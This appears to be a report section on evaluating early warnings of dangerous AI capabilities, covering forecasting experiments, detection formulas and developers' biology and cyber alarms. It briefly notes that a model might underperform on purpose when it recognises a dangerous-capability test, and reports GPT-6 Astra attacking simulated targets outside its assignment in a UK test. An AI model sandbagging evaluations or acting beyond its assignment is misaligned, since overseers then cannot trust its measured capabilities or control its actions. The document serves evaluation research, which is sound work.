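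Holding out cases is harder when there are few of them. The quiescence study had only four earthquakes in each half, and with three crossings it is barely possible. A developer can instead pre-register its rule and scoring method by depositing them with an outside body before the outcomes are known. Pre-registration adds no crossings, but it makes each one stronger evidence. If a single registered benchmark has its alarm on in 20% of windows, it has a 0.8% chance of catching all of the next three crossings by luck. For the best of 100 benchmarks chosen afterwards, that chance is as high as 55%.

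Zechar and Zhuang recommend a stricter kind of test for earthquake forecasts. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability runs forecasters' code in its own testing centres and defines its measures of success in advance. Forecasters can't change the code or its settings during an experiment. When Zechar and Zhuang evaluated RTP, they found it difficult to tell whether the algorithm had changed along the way, and they had to design their own scoring method after the experiment had begun.

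For AI, the registration would need to include the evaluation, the alert threshold, the definition of a crossing and the window. It should also say whether the absence of an alarm counts as a forecast of no crossing, which RTP's developers left open. Finally, it should say how to score a window in which the AI developer halted training because of the alarm. Otherwise, an alarm that led the developer to stop a model just short of a crossing would count as false.

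A developer can register a new rule as a separate entry and act only on that one, while continuing to record what the old rule would have done. Both records remain valid, and this takes little extra work if the old evaluation is easy to run. This answers the main objection, that AI evaluations go out of date quickly and a developer should not have to keep using a poor test to protect an experiment.

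## Early-warning tests run on AI models

Researchers have started to score early warnings on AI models, mostly small ones that they can train many times. Much of this work concerns emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability while a model's overall prediction error, or loss, declines smoothly. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) objects that earlier studies proposed signs of emergence without scoring them as forecasts. Howe aims to measure lead times and false alarms.

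### Forecasting when one ability forms

The ability is induction, which means copying patterns from earlier in a text. If a text mentions "Ada Kowalski" and later "Ada" again, a model capable of induction predicts "Kowalski" next, even if that name never appeared in its training data. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, do this with two kinds of attention head. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. A previous-token head labels each token (a word or part of a word) with the token before it, so "Kowalski" gets the label "follows Ada". When "Ada" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds the token with that label and copies it. Induction heads depend on these labels, so Howe used the formation of a previous-token head as the precursor.

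The main experiment trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which sequences often repeat. The models differed only in their random seeds. Howe dated emergence to when a model's advantage on repeated sequences reached 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. An advantage of 2 nats corresponds to giving the correct token about 7.4 times as much probability. The alarm went off when a score for previous-token attention reached 0.10.

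Induction emerged in all 30 runs, between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. The alarms came in nearly the same order across runs as induction did, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Howe then used 15 of the runs to set a margin of error and gave each of the other 15 a forecast interval about 300 steps wide. Induction emerged within the interval in all 15. Someone who knew only the settings would have had to give all 30 runs the same forecast, with an interval 1,750 steps wide to cover them.

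A simpler rule, which raised an alarm when the training loss fell below a set level, ranked the runs equally well, with the same correlation of 0.977. But its median lead was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the level with hindsight to give the rule its best chance, so it detected the change as it was happening. A high correlation between alarms and events is therefore poor evidence of an early warning unless the lead time is also known.

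The area under the ROC curve has the same weakness, as De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. They tested monitors meant to warn that a language model's text is about to fall into an endless loop. A rule that triggered only when a response reached its maximum length had an almost perfect area, although by then the warning was useless. They also trained 27 probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and measured how much of the period just before a loop each probe flagged. Ranking the probes by area on validation data only weakly predicted their order on this measure on new data (a rank correlation of 0.33), while ranking them by the measure itself predicted it much better (0.94).

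De Negri and colleagues set each alert threshold in advance so that no more than 5% of healthy responses in the validation data triggered an alarm. At those thresholds, their best probes typically gave their first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began in two language models, but after it began in a third. An AI developer could likewise choose a false-alarm rate it can tolerate, set the threshold to match and measure the lead time.

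### Runs in which the ability could not form

A rule that catches 30 emergences out of 30 is of little use if it also raises the alarm when no ability emerges. Records of trained models rarely include cases where an expected ability never appeared, so Howe created some using capability-blocked control runs, which resemble the other runs but lack something that induction requires. Ten models learned the same language without any repetition, which left them nothing to copy. Five more had a single layer, which makes induction impossible. None of the 15 set off the alarm.

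The first ten turned out to be an easy test. Howe had predicted that previous-token heads would form in them anyway and cause false alarms. They didn't form, because they were useful only where there was something to copy. In this language, each token depended only on the one immediately before it, which a model can learn without looking further back.

Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which the next token also depends on an earlier one, so that a previous-token head is useful even when nothing repeats. The precursor rule then raised a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. A second preregistered rule, which required the precursor and early signs of copying in the model's behaviour at the same evaluation, raised no false alarms in those runs. In ten further runs where induction could form, it gave a median lead of 1,900 steps and ranked the times of emergence perfectly. The behavioural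 sign alone briefly gave a false signal in two of these ten, so neither sign was reliable alone.

The combined rule works because its two signals fail for different reasons. The precursor can form because it helps with another task, and early copying can appear and disappear before the real change. A precursor to a dangerous capability may also have ordinary uses. A model that learns to debug software will acquire some of the skills needed for cyber attacks, so an alarm based on those skills alone would go off for every good programming model.

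Howe describes the false-alarm rate as "certified" because the correctly combined rule had no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across all the experiments. Zero in 33 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 8.7%, by the bound given earlier for records without errors. If the rate were 8.7% and the base rate 2%, even a rule that caught every crossing would produce about four false alarms for every true one.

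That calculation is generous, because the precursor alone also gave no false alarms in the 23 blocked runs outside the trap language. Those runs are therefore little evidence of whether adding the behavioural sign prevents false alarms. Only the ten trap runs test that, and zero false alarms in ten runs is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%. At that rate, 93% of alarms would be false. Crossings were also common in these experiments. In the main one, induction emerged in 30 of 45 runs, so no alarm could have had a probability gain above 1.5.

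Howe argues that AI developers could adopt a library of blocked runs more readily than any other part of this work. A developer could train several medium-sized models without any material on a harmless skill, then check whether its evaluations still raised alarms about that skill. This would be expensive, because it takes a great many runs to show that a false-alarm rate is low. Blocking may also fail in larger models, which could learn the skill from related material, so the developer would have to confirm that each model lacked it.

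Some training runs fail to learn an ability without any interference. *Pythia* is a family of small public models, some of which researchers trained ten times with different random seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that some seeds never learned a simple repetition task at smaller sizes, while all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. When the ability did emerge, the point in training at which it appeared varied randomly between seeds. Runs that fail by chance could make better controls than blocked runs because they have the same data and design as the successful ones, so a warning rule can't separate the two based on what a researcher removed.

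Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, studied models that start to misbehave on unrelated questions after further training on narrow material such as risky financial advice. This is a change in behaviour rather than a new capability, but it can be scored in the same way. One of their test datasets was meant to cause such misbehaviour but failed to, which gave them 12 harmless runs to compare with 24 dangerous ones. All the runs used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far larger than Howe's.

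The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved stages of training) and raised a false alarm at 2.0% of the safe ones. Because 46% of all checkpoints were dangerous, about 98% of its alarms were correct. If only 2% were dangerous, the same error rates would make only half of its alarms correct. The 468 checkpoints came from just 36 runs, and neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the sample provides much less evidence than 468 independent cases would. The monitor fired at or before the start of misbehaviour in 20 of the 24 dangerous runs, but an alarm at the start gives no lead time.

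### Blind tests and new training conditions

Howe fixed and published the precursor rule and its 300-step interval before training new models to test them. In the first blind test, the models were wider and their training data was less repetitive, and induction emerged within the interval in all ten runs. In the second, the models learned a different language of the same simple type, and induction emerged within the interval in nine of ten runs. The rule produced no false alarms in the six blocked runs that accompanied these tests. Nineteen successes out of 20 is a good result, but it is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%.

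The lead did not stay at 975 steps under larger changes to the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the time between alarm and emergence, as did halving the batch size, the amount of text per step. Howe then noticed that the alarm tended to come about 84% of the way to emergence, however long that took. Across 80 runs, this share ranged from 74% to 90%.

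Howe labelled the pattern exploratory and turned it into a new rule: induction would emerge at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the alarm sounded. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, the forecast held in all five runs. The new rule is more robust but much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it puts emergence between steps 6,105 and 7,480. That 1,375-step range is not much narrower than the 1,750 steps between the earliest and latest emergence in the original 30 runs. The rule is useful mainly when training conditions are new and nobody knows roughly when to expect the ability.

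Howe met the same difficulty earlier in the project, when developing the scoring method on 466 training runs that show grokking. In grokking, a network first memorises its examples and only much later learns the general rule. A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps with few false alarms. It stopped working when the training method changed, because the change disrupted the signals that had kept false alarms down. Another forecaster seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed a registered retest. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training rather than approaching generalisation. AI developers also change their training methods between generations of models, so they would need to recheck any such monitor each time.

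The precursor also appears in public models that Howe did not train. After training on a billion tokens, an early version of OLMo-2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, had previous-token heads but could not yet copy, an ability it had gained by the next available version, at 21 billion tokens. Such records show that the precursor comes first, but not whether it predicts when an individual run will acquire the ability, because there is usually only one run for each design. All five sets of Pythia models that Howe examined acquired induction at about the same point, so there was no variation to predict.

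This is careful work, and Howe reports the failed predictions along with the successes. But it is a single-author preprint with no sign of peer review, and the registrations are in Howe's own public code repository rather than with an outside body. It covers one harmless ability in models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. Researchers already understood a precursor to induction, but nobody knows of one for designing a pathogen or automating AI research. Howe acknowledges that the results do not establish that the method works for frontier models.

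### Predicting abilities from smaller models

Frontier developers usually train one large model at a time, so they may learn more by comparing models of different sizes than by comparing seeds. But small models often perform no better than chance on a hard task, and a series of near-zero scores gives no trend to extrapolate.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way around this. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more examples move the point of emergence further. They measured a model's general strength by its loss during initial training and described the shift with the formula

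*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

where *E* is the loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on *D* examples, and *k*, *α* and *C* are fitted constants. To predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning, they extrapolated *D* down to the handful of examples that a user might include in a prompt.

They fitted the formula to models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. It worked on all four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. They then removed the stronger of the small models to see how far ahead they could predict. For general knowledge, the furthest successful forecast used models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 for mathematics, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. A shorter-range forecast for mathematics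 narrowly failed, so the 3.9 may be partly luck.

How much notice this gives depends on how fast compute grows. If a developer quadruples its compute each year, a factor of 4.3 gives about a year's notice and a factor of 1.9 gives less than six months. Snell and colleagues also predicted that the ability to solve a hard programming benchmark, which all the Llama 2 models had failed, would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because they had no larger model trained on the same data.

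Later work cast doubt on how widely such methods apply. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined data from earlier studies and found that performance on a specific task followed no predictable trend in most cases. A trend could also appear in one experimental set-up and vanish in another. The four successes still stand, but they are a weak basis for expecting a fifth. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) identifies another source of error. Training after the initial phase can substantially change a model's scores even when the initial compute stays the same, so models of similar size can perform very differently.

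Researchers also disagree about how sudden emergence is. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding that a jump on one metric can be a smooth rise on another. For example, if a ten-step problem counts as solved only when every step is right, a model will seem to improve abruptly even if its accuracy on each step rises steadily. Snell and colleagues reply that the metric people care about may be all-or-nothing, and that two of their benchmarks still showed emergence when they measured the probability of the right answer. A smoother metric, if one exists, is useful for a warning system, but someone still has to work out what value of it corresponds to a dangerous ability.

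*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) is the most striking advance since then. Instead of fine-tuning a weak model, it gives the model hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or one with some words hidden. Models that score almost nothing without help start to get answers right, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the size of the hint. A larger hint has much the same effect as a larger model, so researchers can fit one curve to both hint size and model size and use it to predict the accuracy of a large model with no hint.

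The best forecast with hints used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict how a model trained with 10²³ would do on school mathematics problems. That is a thousandfold increase in compute, compared with about fourfold for the fine-tuning method. The larger model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points, while an ordinary extrapolation from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

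That thousandfold result applies to one benchmark and one family of models. It also depended on averaging over several seeds and on a version of the method in which a stronger model helps select the weak model's output word by word. With only the originally available seeds, this version's average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try their method on safety evaluations. The method needs a correct worked solution for each problem, and writing one for a weapons task would be dangerous.

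There is also little evidence about how often either method gives false alarms. Snell's team chose four benchmarks on which larger models had already succeeded. Van Adrichem's team excluded cases where every model scored zero from their main results because, they said, these cases made prediction trivial. But a forecast that one of those models would succeed would have been a false alarm. Using these methods for warnings would require testing them on abilities that did not appear and counting how often they predicted that one would.

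### A formula for missed crossings

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) use mathematics to study how likely a given set of evaluations is to catch a dangerous model, which experiments on small models do not show. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and estimate how dangerous a model is by the highest level that any test detects. They define test sensitivity, *k*, as the rate at which tests detect danger per unit of the scale.

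If *k* is constant, the chance that the tests detect nothing in a short stretch of length *dy* is 1 − *k* *dy*. A crossing goes unnoticed only if this happens in every stretch between the threshold and the model's true level. Multiplying these chances together for a model that is a distance *d* past the threshold gives

P(crossing detected) = 1 − exp(−*kd*)

| Distance past the threshold | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.1 |
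|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 26% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Models go an average distance of 1/*k* past the threshold before detection, so they get ten times as far with the less sensitive tests (*k* = 0.1) as with *k* = 1. If each new model is one unit more dangerous than the last, a developer with *k* = 1 will usually detect the crossing within one or two models. A developer with *k* = 0.1 has a 39% chance of still not having detected it after about nine or ten models.

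Tests also have to remain highly sensitive to capabilities above the threshold. In one example from Bova and colleagues, the threshold is at level 5 on a scale of 10, and a modest set of tests has less than a 10% chance of never detecting that it has been crossed. If the tests' sensitivity falls to 0.1 beyond level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to design harder tests, that chance rises to 40%. They therefore recommend splitting resources between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

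All of these detections come after the model crosses the capability threshold. Measuring *d* from the alert threshold instead gives the safety buffer needed for a warning beforehand. An 80% chance of an alarm before the model reaches the capability threshold requires *kd* = 1.6. The buffer is therefore 1.6 units when *k* = 1 and 16 units when *k* = 0.1, which is longer than the entire scale in the example.

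The formula leaves out false alarms because Bova and colleagues assume that a model always fails tests for dangers beyond its true level. An alarm can therefore come late, but it never signals a level the model hasn't reached. They made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple and suggest relaxing it in future work. Without false alarms, more testing and a lower alert threshold appear to have no downside, so the formula can help a developer estimate misses but not decide where to set the threshold.

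Taking the highest level that any test detects is especially risky when false alarms are possible, because a single faulty test can determine the result. Adding more tests, as the formula encourages, would raise the false-alarm rate, as it would under any rule that responds to one positive result.

### What the public record can support

To judge early warnings about frontier models, outsiders would need records of how capable models were at different times and what predicted their progress. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast that progress but ended up auditing the data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Costa looked in particular for the compute used to train each system and its time horizon, as calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take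 a skilled person two hours.

Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon. All 35 systems with publicly available weights had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19, including all those released in 2026, had no compute estimate. The gaps are therefore largest for the newest commercial models, which are the ones warnings would concern. Dropping the incomplete records would leave a small, unrepresentative group.

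The measurements are also not very independent. METR's programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. If its tasks favour some kind of model, the same error will affect all 52. Costa doesn't fault METR for this, and credits it with documenting its own limitations, but no comparable programme exists to check its results against.

Revising a benchmark can also shift the date when a system appears to cross a threshold. When Costa compared seven systems on the old and new versions of METR's test, each doubling on the old version corresponded to a roughly 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A scorer who joined the two series could mistake part of this change for faster progress and record a crossing that neither version would show on its own. Seven systems are too few to measure the effect precisely. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31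 systems tested on both versions.

Costa's sample is not exhaustive, and the audit is another single-author preprint. Developers' internal records may also be far more complete than the public record. Costa does not conclude that forecasting is impossible, and allows that forecasts based on release dates may be useful when compute figures are missing. But the public record can't yet support a test of whether compute predicts dangerous capabilities at the frontier.

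### A test with substitute thresholds

Researchers could run a more limited test now by replacing dangerous capabilities with ordinary benchmarks and using a set score as the threshold. For example, they might define a crossing as the first time any public model scores 50% on a benchmark. When the best score reached 30%, they would raise an alarm forecasting a crossing within the next two quarters. The test would need only release dates and published scores, so the missing compute figures would not matter.

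The researchers should choose benchmarks from a catalogue, including hard ones that no model has yet passed, without taking too many from one organisation. They should use one version of each benchmark and run it with the same supporting software every time. They would follow the rules for a sound retrospective test, and could compare the simple 30% rule with an extrapolated trend and with a rule based on hints, which might give more notice.

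Suppose they follow 40 benchmarks for three years, one quarter at a time. Models pass 30 of them, on average in the sixth quarter, and never pass the other ten. If they retire each benchmark once a model passes it, they have 300 windows, 30 with a crossing and 270 without. A rule that catches 24 of the crossings and raises false alarms in 27 of the other windows has a hit rate of 80% (95% confidence interval roughly 63% to 90%) and a false-alarm rate of 10% (roughly 7% to 14%). The imaginary developer would wait 125 years on average to see 30 crossings.

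These intervals are too narrow if one flagship model passes several benchmarks at once. The researchers could allow for this by recalculating the results with one flagship release left out at a time.

The main problem with substituting a benchmark crossing for a dangerous ability is that the link between the two goes untested. A benchmark crossing is itself a score, so the test shows only whether one score can predict another. Karnofsky was concerned that a model might answer written questions well and still be unable to guide an amateur through the work. A warning rule could forecast benchmark scores very well and still raise a false alarm for every such model.

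The base rate would also be different, because people design benchmarks expecting models to improve on them, and developers train their models to do well. In the example, a crossing occurs in 10% of windows, so a much larger share of alarms is true than at a base rate of 2%. The likelihood ratio is more likely than the share of true alarms to carry over to dangerous capabilities, though it may not. Developers may remove dangerous material from the training data, and Bova and colleagues warn that a model might underperform on purpose if it recognises a test of dangerous abilities. Neither is likely with an ordinary mathematics benchmark.

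Researchers could more closely approximate the problem of predicting dangerous capabilities by pairing a cheap written test with a harmless practical task. For instance, they could check whether a model's answers to questions about laboratory methods predict how much it helps novices carry out a safe procedure. This would test the most important step, from written answers to practical help, but each practical trial would be expensive, and there might be only a handful of threshold crossings. Benchmarks are better suited to weeding out bad rules. Predicting one benchmark score from another should be easier than predicting a dangerous capability, so a rule that raises too many false alarms on ordinary benchmarks is unlikely to do better on the harder task.

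## Capability alarms raised by AI developers, and whether they were right

Developers have raised only a few public alarms about dangerous capabilities, nearly all of them about biology or cyber attacks. The table lists the main ones up to early October 2026, along with one case where a developer decided that a model fell short of a threshold. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections against misuse and theft that Anthropic applies to its more dangerous models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of either kind.

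| Date | Developer and model | Domain | Claim | Trigger | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | Higher scores than the previous model; reports from outside testers | Still "significant uncertainty" in February 2026 |
| 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Had reached the alert threshold, but not the critical level | Early-warning evaluations | Depends on Google's later assessments |
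| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical | High, as a precaution | Small gains over models already close to High | No verdict; same rating and caveat for GPT-5 in August |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | High, as a precaution | Assessment for launch | No verdict on this model; a later one reached Critical |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Assessment before release | OpenAI rated it Critical on 1 September |
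| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Known chemical and biological weapons | Had reached CB-1 | Automated tests and tests with people | No outside verdict |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | New chemical and biological weapons | Had not reached CB-2, "with some uncertainty" | Automated tests and tests with people | Outside reviewers question how few experts took part |

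### What a precautionary alarm claims

Several of these alarms are precautionary, meaning that the developer claims only that it can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's policy required it to strengthen its protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below one. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explains in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that Claude Opus 4 was risky, only that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

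OpenAI likewise rated ChatGPT agent High, the level it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but conceded that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. It used almost the same words for GPT-5 a few weeks later. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a social media post quoted by Fortune (2025) that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards would still have been "deeply irresponsible".

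A precautionary alarm can be justified even if the model turns out to lack the capability. Suppose a developer raises an alarm whenever it can't put the chance of a crossing below 10%, and the true chance averages 20% over ten such alarms. About two of the alarms should then be true and eight false, and the developer would have been right each time to say that it couldn't rule out a crossing. None of the precautionary alarms in the table came with a probability, so nobody can calculate how many should prove false.

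The trend in capabilities also contributed a good deal to the 2025 alarms. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that, after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. An alarm at the next flagship was therefore likely whatever the tests showed, which is close to the reference rule of raising an alarm at every flagship. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 but not to the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which it released at the same time. Its tests did separate the two models, but a rule of flagging only the strongest model would have separated them the same way.

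OpenAI's reasoning was similar. It considered its earlier models to be "on the cusp" of High and thought that a series of small improvements could carry a model over the line. The test results for ChatGPT agent were mixed:

- On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, it did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but stayed below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs.
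- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.
- Seven outside experts thought it could help graduate students and researchers from other fields a great deal. They also thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that its mistakes could set back people with some experience by months.

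Someone could cite these results for either verdict, because the level is defined by whether the help is "meaningful" and the tests do not establish how much help counts as meaningful.

### Developers as judges of their own alarms

The developer that raises an alarm usually decides whether it was right. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it promised to keep evaluating Claude Opus 4 and said it might remove the protections if the model proved below the threshold. Nine months later, in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors, and concluded only that these models "potentially do meet" the threshold.

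By then, Anthropic had stopped running its most informative test, the trial with human participants, on its strongest models. It gave ASL-3 protections to every model at least as capable as Opus 4 and kept these expensive trials for weaker models, where the result could change the level of protection. Its summary of the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 therefore reuses the Opus 4 results for two of the most labour-intensive tests. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it means a false alarm may never be discovered.

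A finding that a model is below a threshold can also rest on thin evidence. In the same risk report, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models, so this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. One of the 16 had never directly answered the key question. Colleagues who use the same model for similar work at the same company may also share blind spots, so their answers provide less evidence than 16 independent tests would.

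MCNAIR, an outside group, raised a similar concern about the finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. The finding depends mostly on experts' reports that the model lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three of them assessed the model's help with chemical weapons, so the finding could depend on who was invited.

The developer also controls the definition of the event. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policy changes, compares two versions of the CB-2 threshold. The older version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer one, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it could change whether a model is judged to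 have crossed the threshold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it fell short of CB-2. That description is much closer to the older definition.

### Safeguards and unseen misses

Safeguards make alarms harder for outsiders to check. When the public version of a model has safeguards, a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability, because the safeguards may have caused the refusal. To test an alarm independently, outsiders therefore need a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

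A scorer also has reason to check that the safeguards announced with an alarm were actually running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's biological filters did not run on contractor traffic for eleven months after the ASL-3 activation. These chats are a poor guide to what an attacker could have done with an unfiltered model, because contractors are not representative of would-be attackers.

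A missed crossing is even harder to find, because nobody announces it. Anthropic (2026) reported disrupting cases of misuse, including biological misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one involved models less capable than the Fable and Mythos class, and the exception involved illicit copying of a model's abilities. These cases show that people sought harmful help from models below the frontier. To count one as a missed crossing, a scorer would also need to know that the developer had judged the model to be below the threshold and that the model's help was enough to meet the definition.

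Some outside researchers suspect that developers have already missed models crossing dangerous capability thresholds. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments give false comfort by treating tacit knowledge, or practical skill that is hard to write down, as a barrier. Among its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. If the paper is right, developers may have cleared some models that could already help a determined amateur build a biological weapon. But making an explosive is a different task from working with a virus, and one man's success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, a weakness shared by studies that look only at systems that collapsed.

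### The evidence on biology

Anthropic's own evidence comes mostly from a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon and experts graded them. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants had up to two days. Some had only the internet, while others could also use Claude without its safeguards.

The internet-only group scored 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. Anthropic reports this as a 2.53-fold improvement, below its ASL-3 threshold of 2.8. That threshold corresponds to a score of about 70%, which is well within the margin of error, so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below it. Claude Sonnet 4 was further below the threshold, with a score of 42% and a 1.7-fold improvement. All the participants, including those with Opus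 4, made critical errors.

A better plan on paper may be of little use in a laboratory. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) raised this problem within weeks of the ASL-3 activation. In a 2024 laboratory experiment with eight people, Anthropic had found no sign that Claude helped. All the participants did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think. However, the tasks were basic, and eight people are too few to reveal any but a very large effect.

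The best independent check so far is a laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. It included 153 novices, some of whom could use mid-2025 AI models. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people with AI and five without. For a typical individual task, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

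These figures do not refute the 2025 alarms, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 28% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 300 people in each group.

The estimate for individual tasks is more informative but still inconclusive. Assuming that 0.74 to 2.62 is a 95% interval and that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the result is about as likely if AI doubles the chance of success as if it makes no difference (a likelihood ratio of 0.93), so the trial barely changes the odds between the two. The trial is evidence against much larger effects, since a 2.8-fold improvement has a likelihood ratio of only 0.17 compared with no improvement. A smaller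 effect on task success would not contradict Anthropic's planning trial, which measured the quality of written plans.

It is also unclear what result would have counted as crossing a threshold. Anthropic's threshold in 2025 was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education, and neither it nor OpenAI's definition of High specifies a required improvement in laboratory success. Readers could therefore disagree about whether a 1.4-fold improvement is significant. The average novice may also be the wrong person to study. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent were most worried about a resourceful novice who persists, and an average over 153 people could hide a large benefit to a few of them.

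In a literal sense, the trial supports the precautionary alarms, because the developers claimed only that they could not rule out a substantial effect in 2025, and the trial, which was independent, could not rule one out either. It does not show that any model crossed a threshold. It also can't be used to judge Anthropic's later finding on CB-1, which concerns a much newer model, and no comparable trial of 2026 models has been published.

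### The evidence on cyber attacks

Cyber abilities are easier to check because testers can build a simulated network and let a model attempt a complete attack without endangering anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has provided the main outside evidence. Its May 2026 cyber results already showed models ahead of the earlier trend.

In September, The Next Web reported the Institute's results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model completed an attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can therefore complete such attacks at least 29.2% of the time under those conditions. The comparison with Sol is harder to interpret, because Sol's lower figure may reflect greater restraint instead of less skill.

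These results make OpenAI's alarm more credible, but they don't establish that Astra reached Critical. The test took place in a simulation. There is no agreed success rate at which a model becomes Critical, and OpenAI made the classification itself.

If OpenAI's decision was correct, its statement of 7 August is the closest thing in the record to a hit. It came 25 days before the Critical rating and 27 days before OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers. OpenAI used some of that time to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. But the alarm concerned a model that already existed, so the 25 days measure how long OpenAI took to decide on the rating and may not be lead time before the crossing itself. The alarm would also earn few points under a gambling score if the reference model followed the trend, because a trend that steep would already have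 made a crossing fairly likely.

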